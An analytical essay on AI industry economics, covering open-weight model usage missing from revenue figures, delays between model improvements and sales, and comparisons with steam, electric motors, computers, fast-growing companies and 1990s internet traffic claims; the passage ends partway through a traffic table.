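Hosting companies' revenue gives a better idea of the money involved. In July 2026, Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* reported a run rate above $1 billion on more than 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly as many as Google's API handled in late October. That is about 7 cents per million tokens, compared with $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of Fireworks' tokens come from specialised models and its count may include reused text. Competition also hasn't simply pushed down what open-weight hosts earn per token. Fireworks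 (2026) reports that revenue grew fivefold in a year while daily tokens rose from 15 trillion to over 40 trillion, so revenue per token nearly doubled.

*How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) uses Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI as indicators of open-weight use, since the big cloud companies don't separate it from the rest. Lambert calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise", and his own example supports this. In November he reported that Fireworks' customised models alone handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day, after more than doubling since the summer. But in July Fireworks had already attributed over 95% of its 40 trillion daily tokens to specialised models. Both statements can be true only if the November figure was well above 40 trillion or the definitions changed.

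Enterprise surveys are less informative than their sample sizes suggest. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models at 40%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). a16z, an OpenAI investor, surveyed chief information officers and put OpenAI's share at about 56% in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Together those shares would leave about 4% for Google and everyone else, so the two surveys can't describe the same market. Both also measure spending, so they barely count firms that run free models on their own servers.

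### Why download counts mislead

People often cite download totals from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, as a measure of use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, treats the number of recent general-purpose models among the site's most downloaded as a sign of how quickly such models spread.

Download counts don't reliably show how much a model is used. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, who download nothing themselves. An automated software test can download the same file a hundred times a day without serving any users.

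People may try a model without coming to rely on it. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate the gap.

### Estimating self-hosted use from chips

Nobody counts the tokens that firms generate on their own machines, but the hardware sets a rough scale:

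value of self-hosted use = chips running open-weight models × yearly rent per chip × share of time in use

AllMind found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips from the company, which now includes xAI, for $1.25 billion a month, or about $46,000 per chip per year. If firms, universities and governments together ran open-weight models on the same number of chips and kept them busy 30% of the time, renting the computing they used would cost about $4.5 billion a year at that price.

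The number of chips is a guess that could easily be three times too high or too low. The other two inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two, since many firms use older, cheaper chips and let them sit idle overnight. If all three errors went the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 12, giving a range of $0.4 billion to $54 billion. Independent errors partly cancel, and combining them gives a factor of about 4.4, or roughly $1 billion to $20 billion. These figures exclude models run on phones and laptops, which would add to the total.

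### How a free model limits prices

Open-weight models can also reduce what leading developers earn from their customers. A buyer has no reason to pay more for a closed model than the price of the open one plus the value of the closed model's extra quality on the task. Once an open model does a task equally well, buyers will pay more for the closed one only out of habit, for convenience, or because they trust it more.

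How soon that happens depends on how far open models lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

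A three-month lag for open models is probably near the short end for practical work. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

In this invented example, a free model catches up with a leading developer on its older tasks:

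| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, leading developer | 100 trillion tokens at $2 per million | 125 trillion at $0.40 |
| Old tasks, free model | None | 275 trillion |
| New tasks, leading developer | None | 30 trillion at $5 |
| Total use | 100 trillion | 430 trillion |
| Leading developer's revenue | $200 million | $200 million |

Use has more than quadrupled and the developer's best model can do new things, but revenue hasn't changed. A forecaster who relied on revenue would conclude that progress had stalled.

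Actual prices show some sign of this pressure. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year, though better chips and competition between closed developers also contributed. AllMind noticed that Anthropic cancelled a 50% increase in Sonnet 5's price planned for 1 September 2026, but competition from cheaper closed models could explain the cancellation as well as competition from free models could. Open models' prices can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August.

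### Buyers who still pay for the best model

Vercel's data is evidence against a general fall in closed models' prices. The average price per token on Vercel fell 13.6% in July and, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), another 23.2% in August, a total fall of about a third. But if open and closed models had each kept their June prices, the shift towards open models would have lowered the average by almost exactly as much. Closed tokens therefore cost nearly the same in August as in June, even though open-weight use had surged.

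Anthropic's customers seem especially willing to pay. In July, the company received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens, at an average price per token 4.4 times that of other developers. Its share of spending was 61% in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, so the share rose as cheap alternatives spread.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. This is weak evidence about how buyers respond to price, because it compares different models and the expensive ones are usually better. It does suggest that a low price isn't enough to win customers.

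Small differences in quality may matter a lot to a business. On a test of professional work reported by Mozilla, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means that judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models never quite catch up. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from its newest models, which fits that account.

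### How much revenue misses

Hosted open-weight models accounted for between 4% and 14% of spending on Vercel's gateway. OpenAI's and Anthropic's metered sales were running at up to about $89 billion a year in October, if all of OpenAI's business revenue was metered. At Vercel's shares, that implies $4 billion to $15 billion a year of spending on hosted open-weight models. Gateway users probably favour open models more than most buyers do, so my middle guess is $7 billion. Adding $4.5 billion for self-hosted use brings the total to about $12 billion, or 9% of the two developers' combined run rate of $131 billion, with a plausible range of about 4% to 27%. That $12 billion is little more than one month of growth at the autumn's pace.

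Open-weight use could be valued at closed models' prices to measure how much work AI does rather than what people spend on it. That would add about $86 billion, or two thirds, since closed tokens on Vercel cost about eight times as much as open ones in August and Anthropic's revenue is nearly seven times its serving cost. This is surely too high, because more than half of open-model use on OpenRouter in 2025 was role-play and storytelling, and many people who generate stories for pennies would generate far fewer at eight times the price.

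Including spending on open-weight models changes the estimate of growth less than it changes the estimate of total spending. If spending on open-weight models rose from 4% to 14% of the developers' revenue in a year when that revenue quadrupled, total spending would grow 4.4-fold.

Open-weight use has a different effect on timelines if revenue matters mainly because it pays for further progress. Money that goes to hosts and chip suppliers doesn't directly fund the next model, and lower prices leave closed developers with less to spend on training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly treats the long run as a question of economics more than ability. A host's sales of Kimi K3 help pay for the model's successor only if Moonshot can collect under its licence.

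## How quickly better models show up in revenue

Even when customers pay for a better model, revenue lags behind the improvement in ability. The length of the lag depends on the start and end points chosen. It can start when a developer has a working model in-house or when the public can first buy it. It can end when sales first visibly rise or when half of the model's eventual extra revenue has come in. The halfway point is much harder to observe, since nobody knows the eventual total until the model is obsolete.

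### The steps of the delay

A developer's own staff use a new model first, which brings in no money directly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its revenue could not have reflected the model's abilities for those seven months.

Existing customers can try a new model within days of its release, often by changing one setting, but published revenue figures take longer to reflect a change in sales. Anthropic's run rate covers 28 days of metered use, so even an overnight jump in sales takes four weeks to show up fully. Quarterly accounts are slower. If sales jumped in mid-August, the first full quarter at the new level would run from October to December. Anthropic published its last quarterly results 33 days after the quarter ended, so at that pace it would report this one in early February.

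Firms that have built a model into their software have to test a replacement before they switch, and many put it off. The daily news briefing *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026) reports that OpenAI will shut down three GPT-5 models in its API on 11 December 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so some customers could have stayed on it for 16 months.

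Procurement (the security review, budget and contract) mostly delays new customers, because existing ones on metered plans can spend more without signing anything. But it can also go quickly. For example, Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that business subscriptions to Claude Code, its coding agent, had quadrupled since the start of the year.

Finally, the developer needs enough computing capacity to serve the new demand. It can avoid the long wait for multi-year contracts by paying extra for short-term supply, which made up about half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reports that the company expects to replace that capacity with cheaper long-term supply as its dedicated infrastructure comes online.

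### Progress and diffusion

Revenue from progress comes from customers paying for something that earlier models couldn't do, while revenue from diffusion comes from wider use of existing abilities. You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve, or whether customers adopt AI once and demand then levels off. If each level has its own curve, total revenue is:

revenue at time *t* = Σ *V*ᵢ × *F*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

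Here *V*ᵢ is the yearly revenue that level *i* eventually adds, *t*ᵢ is its release date, and *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have adopted it after a given time. In this invented example, the first model eventually adds $10 billion a year, and a second, released at the end of year 2, could add $30 billion. Adoption reaches 20% after one year, 60% after two, 90% after three and 100% after four.

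| End of year | Each level starts its own curve | Existing users upgrade at once | Demand for AI levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 | $15 billion | $36 billion | $9 billion |
| 4 | $28 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 | $37 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |

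The middle column adds a third possibility to You and Bye's two, and it matters for interpreting revenue in 2026. When existing users upgrade at once, revenue grows sixfold in a year and then nearly stops growing, even though the new model is as good as the one in the first column. A burst of growth followed by a slowdown can therefore reflect fast adoption and doesn't necessarily mean that progress is running out.

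Anthropic's customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. If that figure compares the same quarter in each year, they supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion in third-quarter revenue, or nearly three quarters, and most of the growth came from firms that were already buying. But a firm can spend more because the model does more for each programmer or because more of its programmers use it, and only the first is progress in the models.

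### ChatGPT and GPT-4

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model from 2020, was a niche product that earned the company at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to You and Bye. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose more than tenfold during 2023, passing $1 billion, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024.

The demand must have been new, because rivals had hardly any customers to lose. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2023 was about $90 million.

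It is harder to say how much of this growth came from better models. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early in 2022, so much of the ability was months old when the public first used it. The change in November was a free chat window that needed no programming. In February 2023 OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version, and at first it offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT mainly to those subscribers. Because OpenAI had no consumer subscriptions before, its revenue would have jumped even with the old model. GPT-4 probably helped keep people paying, but it launched too soon after the subscription for anyone to separate their effects on revenue.

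### Coding agents after Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025 and the Opus 4.5 model on 24 November. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, calls that month an inflection point, especially for coding. A passage quoted in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026) says the real news from November was that coding agents "got good", though "it took a little while for this to become clear".

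Claude Code's revenue followed a similar path. InterCapital estimates it at $1 billion annualised in November 2025. Anthropic announced in February that it was above $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it must have been about $1.2 billion then. It therefore grew perhaps 20% between November and New Year and over 100% in the next six weeks, which suggests a delay of five or six weeks before sales took off.

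The true delay may have been shorter. Programmers work less in late December, which would have lowered the starting figure and exaggerated the January jump.

The number of weekly users also doubled over those six weeks, so most of the extra revenue came from more people using the tool. This is what we would expect if a new level of capability starts its own adoption curve. Anthropic's total revenue run rate grew from $9 billion to $14 billion in the same period and reached $30 billion by April. Claude Code directly accounted for only about a quarter of the $5 billion increase, though other companies also pay by the token to run their coding tools on Claude.

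Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that progress on METR's test of coding ability had continued at a rapid pace, and that the shift in real-world use may have been even bigger. One possible reason that gradual improvement produced such a sudden rise in sales is that small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. That difference can turn an agent that needs too much supervision into one worth paying for.

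Rivals' losses can't explain the surge in Anthropic's revenue, since OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $23 billion a year, somewhat above its run rate at the end of 2025. Releases other than Opus 4.5 may have contributed. Anthropic launched more than thirty products and features in January alone, including Cowork, which applies Claude Code's methods to office work, and it released Opus 4.6 in early February. Opus 4.5 probably accounts for much of the growth in January, but a shrinking share through the spring.

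### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, which Mowshowitz blames partly on the unpopular releases of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Claude Fable, Anthropic's top public model, also had problems over data retention. Customers whose rules forbid suppliers to keep their data may have to refuse even the best model, which would delay adoption at the procurement step.

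Customers moving to OpenAI would explain at most about a third of Anthropic's shortfall. If Anthropic's growth had slowed only to 100%, its revenue would have been $6.2 billion higher. OpenAI's revenue was about $2.1 billion above what its second-quarter growth rate would have produced, and not all of that necessarily came from Anthropic's customers. The share explained would be smaller still if Anthropic could have kept growing at 144%. Some of the rest may have gone to Google, whose model revenue isn't public.

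Mowshowitz also mentions claims that use falls in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Summer holidays surely have some effect on a product that people mostly use at work, but they would have had to cut use by 40% for the whole quarter to reduce growth from 144% to 47% by themselves. Anthropic also showed no obvious summer weakness in 2025, when its third-quarter revenue exceeded its revenue for the first half of the year, though Claude Code was new then and could have hidden a dip. One earlier summer isn't enough to estimate a seasonal pattern, particularly in a business that has since grown twelvefold.

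Weaker models seem to be the best single explanation, with price cuts, holidays and a return to more normal growth each contributing. The 14% rise in October, after the release of Opus 5.5 in September, fits this explanation, but the end of the holidays would explain it equally well.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

The usual explanation for OpenAI's run rate staying at about $50 billion through October and November is the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Opus 5.5 over it for coding, but praised its ability to operate a computer. Both consumers and businesses increased their spending less than OpenAI had hoped, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

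A disappointing model doesn't fully explain OpenAI's lack of growth, because customers can keep using the previous one. You and Bye expect diffusion alone to keep the industry's revenue growing for a while after progress stops. If the same is true of OpenAI, its revenue should have grown at least a little, so something must have offset that growth. 박 reports that ChatGPT's advertising revenue has reached $3 billion a year. If the $50 billion includes it, and most of it is new since September, OpenAI's other sales shrank by as much as 6%.

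Customers moving to rivals would best explain OpenAI's stall. OpenAI was about $12.5 billion short of its internal target, and Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. Ghosts in the Machine also links the stall to pressure from Anthropic. Google's Neon and Amazon's Ergo came out in late November and early December, too late to explain much of it. But Anthropic would have grown in October anyway, so we can only guess how much of its gain came from OpenAI. Customers may also have switched to OpenAI's own cheaper models, which would lower its revenue even if no one left.

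### What an event study would need

Economists often separate causes like these with an event study, which compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend would have produced. For a model release, the calculation is:

excess revenue = actual revenue − (revenue before release × (1 + *g*)ⁿ)

where *g* is the weekly growth rate before the release and *n* is the number of weeks since. The useful version does this for rivals too. Suppose a developer sells $1.3 billion a week, growing 2% a week, and its rival sells $0.8 billion, growing 1%. Eight weeks after a release, the trends predict $1.52 billion and $0.87 billion. If actual sales are $1.75 billion and $0.75 billion, the developer has gained $0.23 billion and the rival has lost $0.12 billion. About half of the gain came from switching and the other half from new demand.

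Nobody outside the companies can run this properly, because OpenAI publishes no regular series and Anthropic's public accounts are only quarterly.

More frequent data wouldn't fully separate the effects of individual models, because releases come too close together. Willison notes that the title of best model changed hands five times among three providers in November 2025, so an eight-week window around any one of those releases would include several others. Developers also choose their release dates, sometimes in response to a rival's launch, so the trend before a release isn't a reliable baseline. Estimates from the four cases here probably overstate the typical effect, because commentators rarely write about models that changed nothing.

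Staggered releases offer a better chance to measure how quickly a better model raises revenue. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a model reached one cloud several weeks before another, Anthropic could compare sales growth on the two, since most other influences would affect both. Gateways that count tokens by model could do something similar with daily data, though their customers switch models more readily than most firms do.

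### When developers hold models back

Developers often don't sell their best models soon after they have them, though every calculation so far assumes they do. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse filters, which block dangerous requests. While the pause lasts, Anthropic's models can get better without changing what customers can buy.

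If a developer paused model releases, its revenue might hold up for some time, since customers could go on adopting its existing models. But models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. After a six-month pause, all of its models would be at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. Rivals that kept releasing models would also take some of its sales. If Anthropic's growth slowed as a result, a forecaster who didn't allow for the pause would lengthen their timelines for a reason unrelated to AI capabilities.

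Governments can also keep capabilities off the market. The US National Security Agency has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small group that coordinates with the agency, according to press reports collected by Ghosts in the Machine. Models able to break widely used encryption would alarm many people but might never produce any revenue.

Faster progress could lengthen this part of the delay. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules slow releases, the gap between the best model and the best product would widen just as models started improving faster. The statement is weak evidence that the threshold is close, because it appears among the risk factors, where companies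 tend to list anything that might happen.

### A range for the delay

The estimates below are for a model that existing customers can start using without changing how they work. The seven months for in-house testing is how long GPT-4 took, and the other estimates are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Stage | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| In-house use and testing | 1 month | 7 months |
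| Release to a visible rise in sales | 1 month | 3 months |
| Rise in sales to a published figure | 1 month | 4 months |
| Total | 3 months | 14 months |

About six months seems a reasonable middle guess for the delay before a model improvement becomes visible in revenue, though the full effect takes longer. A model that required firms to reorganise their work could take years to pay off, as older technologies often did, and a pause on releases could extend the delay indefinitely.

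METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon of the newest models doubles every four months, and Lifland estimated every four and a half. With a four-month doubling time and a six-month delay in revenue, the newest in-house models would have a horizon about 2.8 times as long as that of the models whose sales are just becoming visible. With a 14-month delay, the ratio would be about 11. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month delay would give a ratio of eight.

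The delay might shorten or lengthen. Better models can do more of their own installation and testing, which would shorten integration, and Claude Code took only nine months to reach $2.5 billion. But a firm that takes nine months to approve a tool may find two newer versions on sale by then and decide to wait.

If models do improve faster than customers can adopt them, more and more of their ability will go unused. You and Bye suppose that the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and that AI progress then stops. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, which means that further adoption alone would more than triple sales.

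## Early revenue growth of past technologies and companies

Economists have measured how long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity, which helps in estimating how long existing AI would take to spread through the economy and change it. Analysts have also compared AI developers with earlier fast-growing companies, which helps in estimating how long the developers' rapid sales growth might last. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because a company can grow very fast by selling something that matters little to the economy, and a technology can transform an economy without any single seller growing fast.

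### Steam

Steam, electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, which start out crude, improve for a long time, spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated steam's effect on British productivity by growth accounting, a method that divides growth in output per worker among its sources. For steam engines the calculation is roughly:

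yearly contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth in steam power per worker) + (saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP ÷ years in the period)

Between 1870 and 1910, steam engines accounted for 2.2% of income and steam power per worker grew 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year.

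Crafts's figures also allow an estimate of Britain's spending on steam power, the nearest thing to a revenue series. The estimate is crude because the costs are for a Lancashire textile mill, except in 1760, when they are for a mine.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Yearly cost per horsepower | Estimated yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | £33.5 | £0.17 million |
| 1800 | 35,000 | £20.4 | £0.7 million |
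| 1830 | 160,000 | £20.4 | £3.3 million |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | £8.0 | £16.5 million |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | £4.0 | £38.6 million |

Spending grew only about 4–5% a year up to 1870. From 1830 to 1870, horsepower rose thirteenfold while spending rose fivefold, so spending understated the growth in use.

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Steam engines and railways added 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1800 and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution then rose to 0.20 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the journal version, dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

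Much of that delay came from waiting for better engines. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned so much coal that water wheels stayed competitive for decades. High-pressure engines became economic in textile mills only in the 1840s. Adoption was faster once engineers had a design that worked for a particular use. The first major railway opened in 1830, railway capital equalled 30% of GDP by 1855, and railways added 0.16 percentage points to annual productivity growth in their first two decades.

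### Electric motors

According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), American factories probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. By 1889 they had about 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, 0.25% of their total power. Motors still supplied less than 5% in 1899, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. They supplied 78% in 1929.

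In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working, a breakdown could stop a whole room, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. Engineers then gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and later each machine its own motor. History News Network reports that factories were then redesigned on a single floor around the flow of materials, and that workers could start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts.

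Devine's figures show that the productivity gain came late. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew about 1.3% a year in the three decades before 1919 and 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose 50% over the next ten years.

The economist Paul David linked this jump to electric motors in *Computer and Dynamo*, which found that industries that installed more of them tended to have a larger acceleration in total factor productivity, the output from a given combination of labour and capital. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the result as a new kind of factory, built around the dynamo, that saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

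The comparison between industries is suggestive, but electricity was not the only cause. The First World War and the immigration controls that followed cut off the supply of cheap untrained labour, which gave factory owners another reason to reorganise. Thirteen of the 14 main industry groups sped up in the 1920s, which either a general-purpose technology or a nationwide labour shortage would produce.

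### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Companies began buying computers in the early 1950s. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argued that computers' effect on productivity was already fairly large by then. Using estimates by the economists Oliner and Sichel, Crafts attributed 0.68 percentage points a year of American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990 to computers, software and telecoms equipment, well above steam's contribution in its best period. The contribution rose to 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001, although a different method of adjusting prices for quality would lower both figures a little.

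These contributions add up to about 27% over 28 years for computing and about 20% over the 80 years to 1910 for steam. Few people would call the late twentieth century a bigger transformation than the industrial revolution, which included much more than steam. So "comparable to the industrial revolution" must mean more than matching steam's contribution in the growth accounts.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers an explanation for such delays. Firms that adopt a new general-purpose technology also have to redesign their procedures, retrain staff and develop new products. National accounts mostly don't count this spending as investment, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing and too high once the investment pays off.

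Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm buys an AI system, and five workers spend a year rewriting procedures for it. Output falls to $9.5 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops 5%, although those five workers have made something valuable. Two years later, the new procedures raise output to $11 million, and measured productivity is 10% above where it started. Statisticians who never counted the procedures as an investment don't count them as an input to the higher output either.

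The three economists estimated the missing investment from stock prices. If investors value companies at far more than their recorded assets, and the gap is largest at companies with many computers, the gap probably reflects unrecorded investments made alongside the computers. After adding the unrecorded investments associated with hardware and software, they put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16% above the official level. The method assumes that share prices reflect what companies are really worth. In a boom it would count investors' enthusiasm as investment, so using it on AI companies' customers today would be risky.

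The J-curve weakens one argument against short timelines, that AI can't be very useful because productivity statistics have hardly moved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds productivity gains in narrow tasks but only early and mixed evidence for whole economies. Both successful and disappointing technologies would produce that pattern in their first years.

Customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. DeLong concludes in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that nobody knows whether they already found it useful or were building the skills to use later models.

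### How fast earlier computing industries grew

The AI industry as a whole is usually compared with earlier industries by how long each took to reach a given size. *Next 24 months in AI* (2025) estimates that generative AI revenue grew about 230% in 2025, to around $60 billion. It estimates that cloud computing took two years to reach that level, the personal computer nine and the internet 13.

These comparisons depend heavily on the starting date. Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006, so the claim that cloud computing reached $60 billion in two years makes sense only with a much later starting date or a very broad definition of cloud revenue. Generative AI took three years to reach $60 billion counting from ChatGPT's launch, and five counting from 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3.

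Exponential View's report of June 2026 reached a stronger conclusion, that AI revenue is growing three times as fast as revenue in any earlier wave of computing. Its headline figures, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, are revenue of $110 billion over the previous twelve months and a current pace of $175 billion a year. *The State of the AI Economy*, a post on the forum of CFA UK, a professional body for investors, instead presents them as revenue for 2025 and expected revenue for 2026. That would put growth in 2026 at about 60%, but the industry had already reached the $175 billion pace by the summer.

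*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) gives the American mobile phone industry's revenue for every year from 1985 to 2000, which makes the industry a useful comparison. Revenue passed $1 billion in 1988, never doubled in a year after that, and reached $49 billion in 2000, growing 32% a year on average. Mobile phones went on to reach most people on Earth, so a major technology can have revenue growth that is slow by AI's standards.

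### Companies that reached $100 billion

*OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the number of years that leading technology companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. The average growth rates are calculated from its dates.

| Company | Revenue of $1 billion | Revenue of $100 billion | Years | Average growth a year |
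|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1990 | 2018 | 28 | 18% |
| Amazon | 1997 | 2015 | 18 | 29% |
| Google | 2003 | 2017 | 14 | 39% |
| Facebook | 2009 | 2021 | 12 | 47% |
| ByteDance (TikTok's owner) | 2017 | 2023 | 6 | 115% |

FutureSearch concluded that the time was falling by about 40% a decade, which would allow an AI developer to do it in about four years. Five companies are weak evidence of a trend. Inflation also makes the later companies' growth look faster, since American prices more than doubled between 1990 and 2023. All five succeeded, so the table doesn't show how many others passed $1 billion and then stalled.

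Epoch AI found only seven American companies in fifty years whose revenue grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws for both its AI models*. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Others, including the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, grew quickly to $10 billion and then stalled. Neither Moderna nor Cheniere had passed $40 billion.

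Anthropic's run rate went from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, but Epoch AI's list uses annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters to September 2026 was about $35 billion, which is still within the range where Moderna and Cheniere stalled. If its sales stay at October's pace, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, more than eleven times the 2025 figure.

### Growth above 100% a year

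You and Bye call it extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to keep growing faster than 100% a year. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) notes that Snowflake, a data-storage company, took a decade to reach $1 billion in revenue, even though it was doubling its revenue when it went public. OpenAI's revenue was about $1 billion in 2023, $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. If its run rate stays flat through December, its 2026 revenue should be about $35 billion, which would be its third straight year of growth above 100%.

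There are few exceptions. The table shows revenue in billions of dollars for the surge and the years around it, using each company's own financial year.

| Company | Before | Surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.1, then 4.4 |
| Moderna | 0.8 | 18.5 | 19.3, then 6.8, then 3.2 |
| Nvidia | 27 | 61, then 130 | 216 |

Zoom and Moderna grew because of the pandemic. Zoom's growth fell from over 300% to 7% in two years, but its customers stayed and its revenue held at about seven times its pre-pandemic level. Moderna lost more than four fifths of its sales once governments stopped buying vaccines in bulk. An AI developer whose growth slowed would probably keep most of its revenue, as Zoom did, because firms that have built a model into their work need it every month.

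Claude's sales grew because the models improved, not because of a pandemic, and this is the best reason to expect AI growth to last longer than pandemic-driven growth. But a better product can also produce a single burst of growth, and the surge in sales of coding agents may turn out to be one.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is the largest company to have grown this fast, and its revenue exceeded $80 billion a quarter by early 2026. But customers buy its chips largely to train and run AI, so its growth isn't independent evidence about how long AI booms last.

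Comparisons with earlier companies have so far led careful forecasters to underestimate AI companies' revenue. In May 2025, FutureSearch's median forecast was that OpenAI would have a run rate of $39 billion in mid-2027, and OpenAI passed that by September 2026. In Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, thought it very implausible that OpenAI's API business would ever bring in $10 billion. OpenAI's API revenue isn't public, but Anthropic earned about $13 billion from metered fees in the first half of 2026.

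### Internet traffic in the 1990s

During the dot-com boom, many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The idea spread through a 1998 US Department of Commerce report, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko later traced the claim's origin in an email reproduced by Mauch (2010). The department had cited UUNET, a large internet carrier, through another company's white paper, which attributed the estimate to a UUNET executive.

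Doubling every 100 days means growing 12.5-fold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko, both then at AT&T Labs, made their own estimates from the networks that published statistics. The table compares these estimates with what the popular claim implied, starting from the middle of their range for 1997.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
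|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 41,000 |
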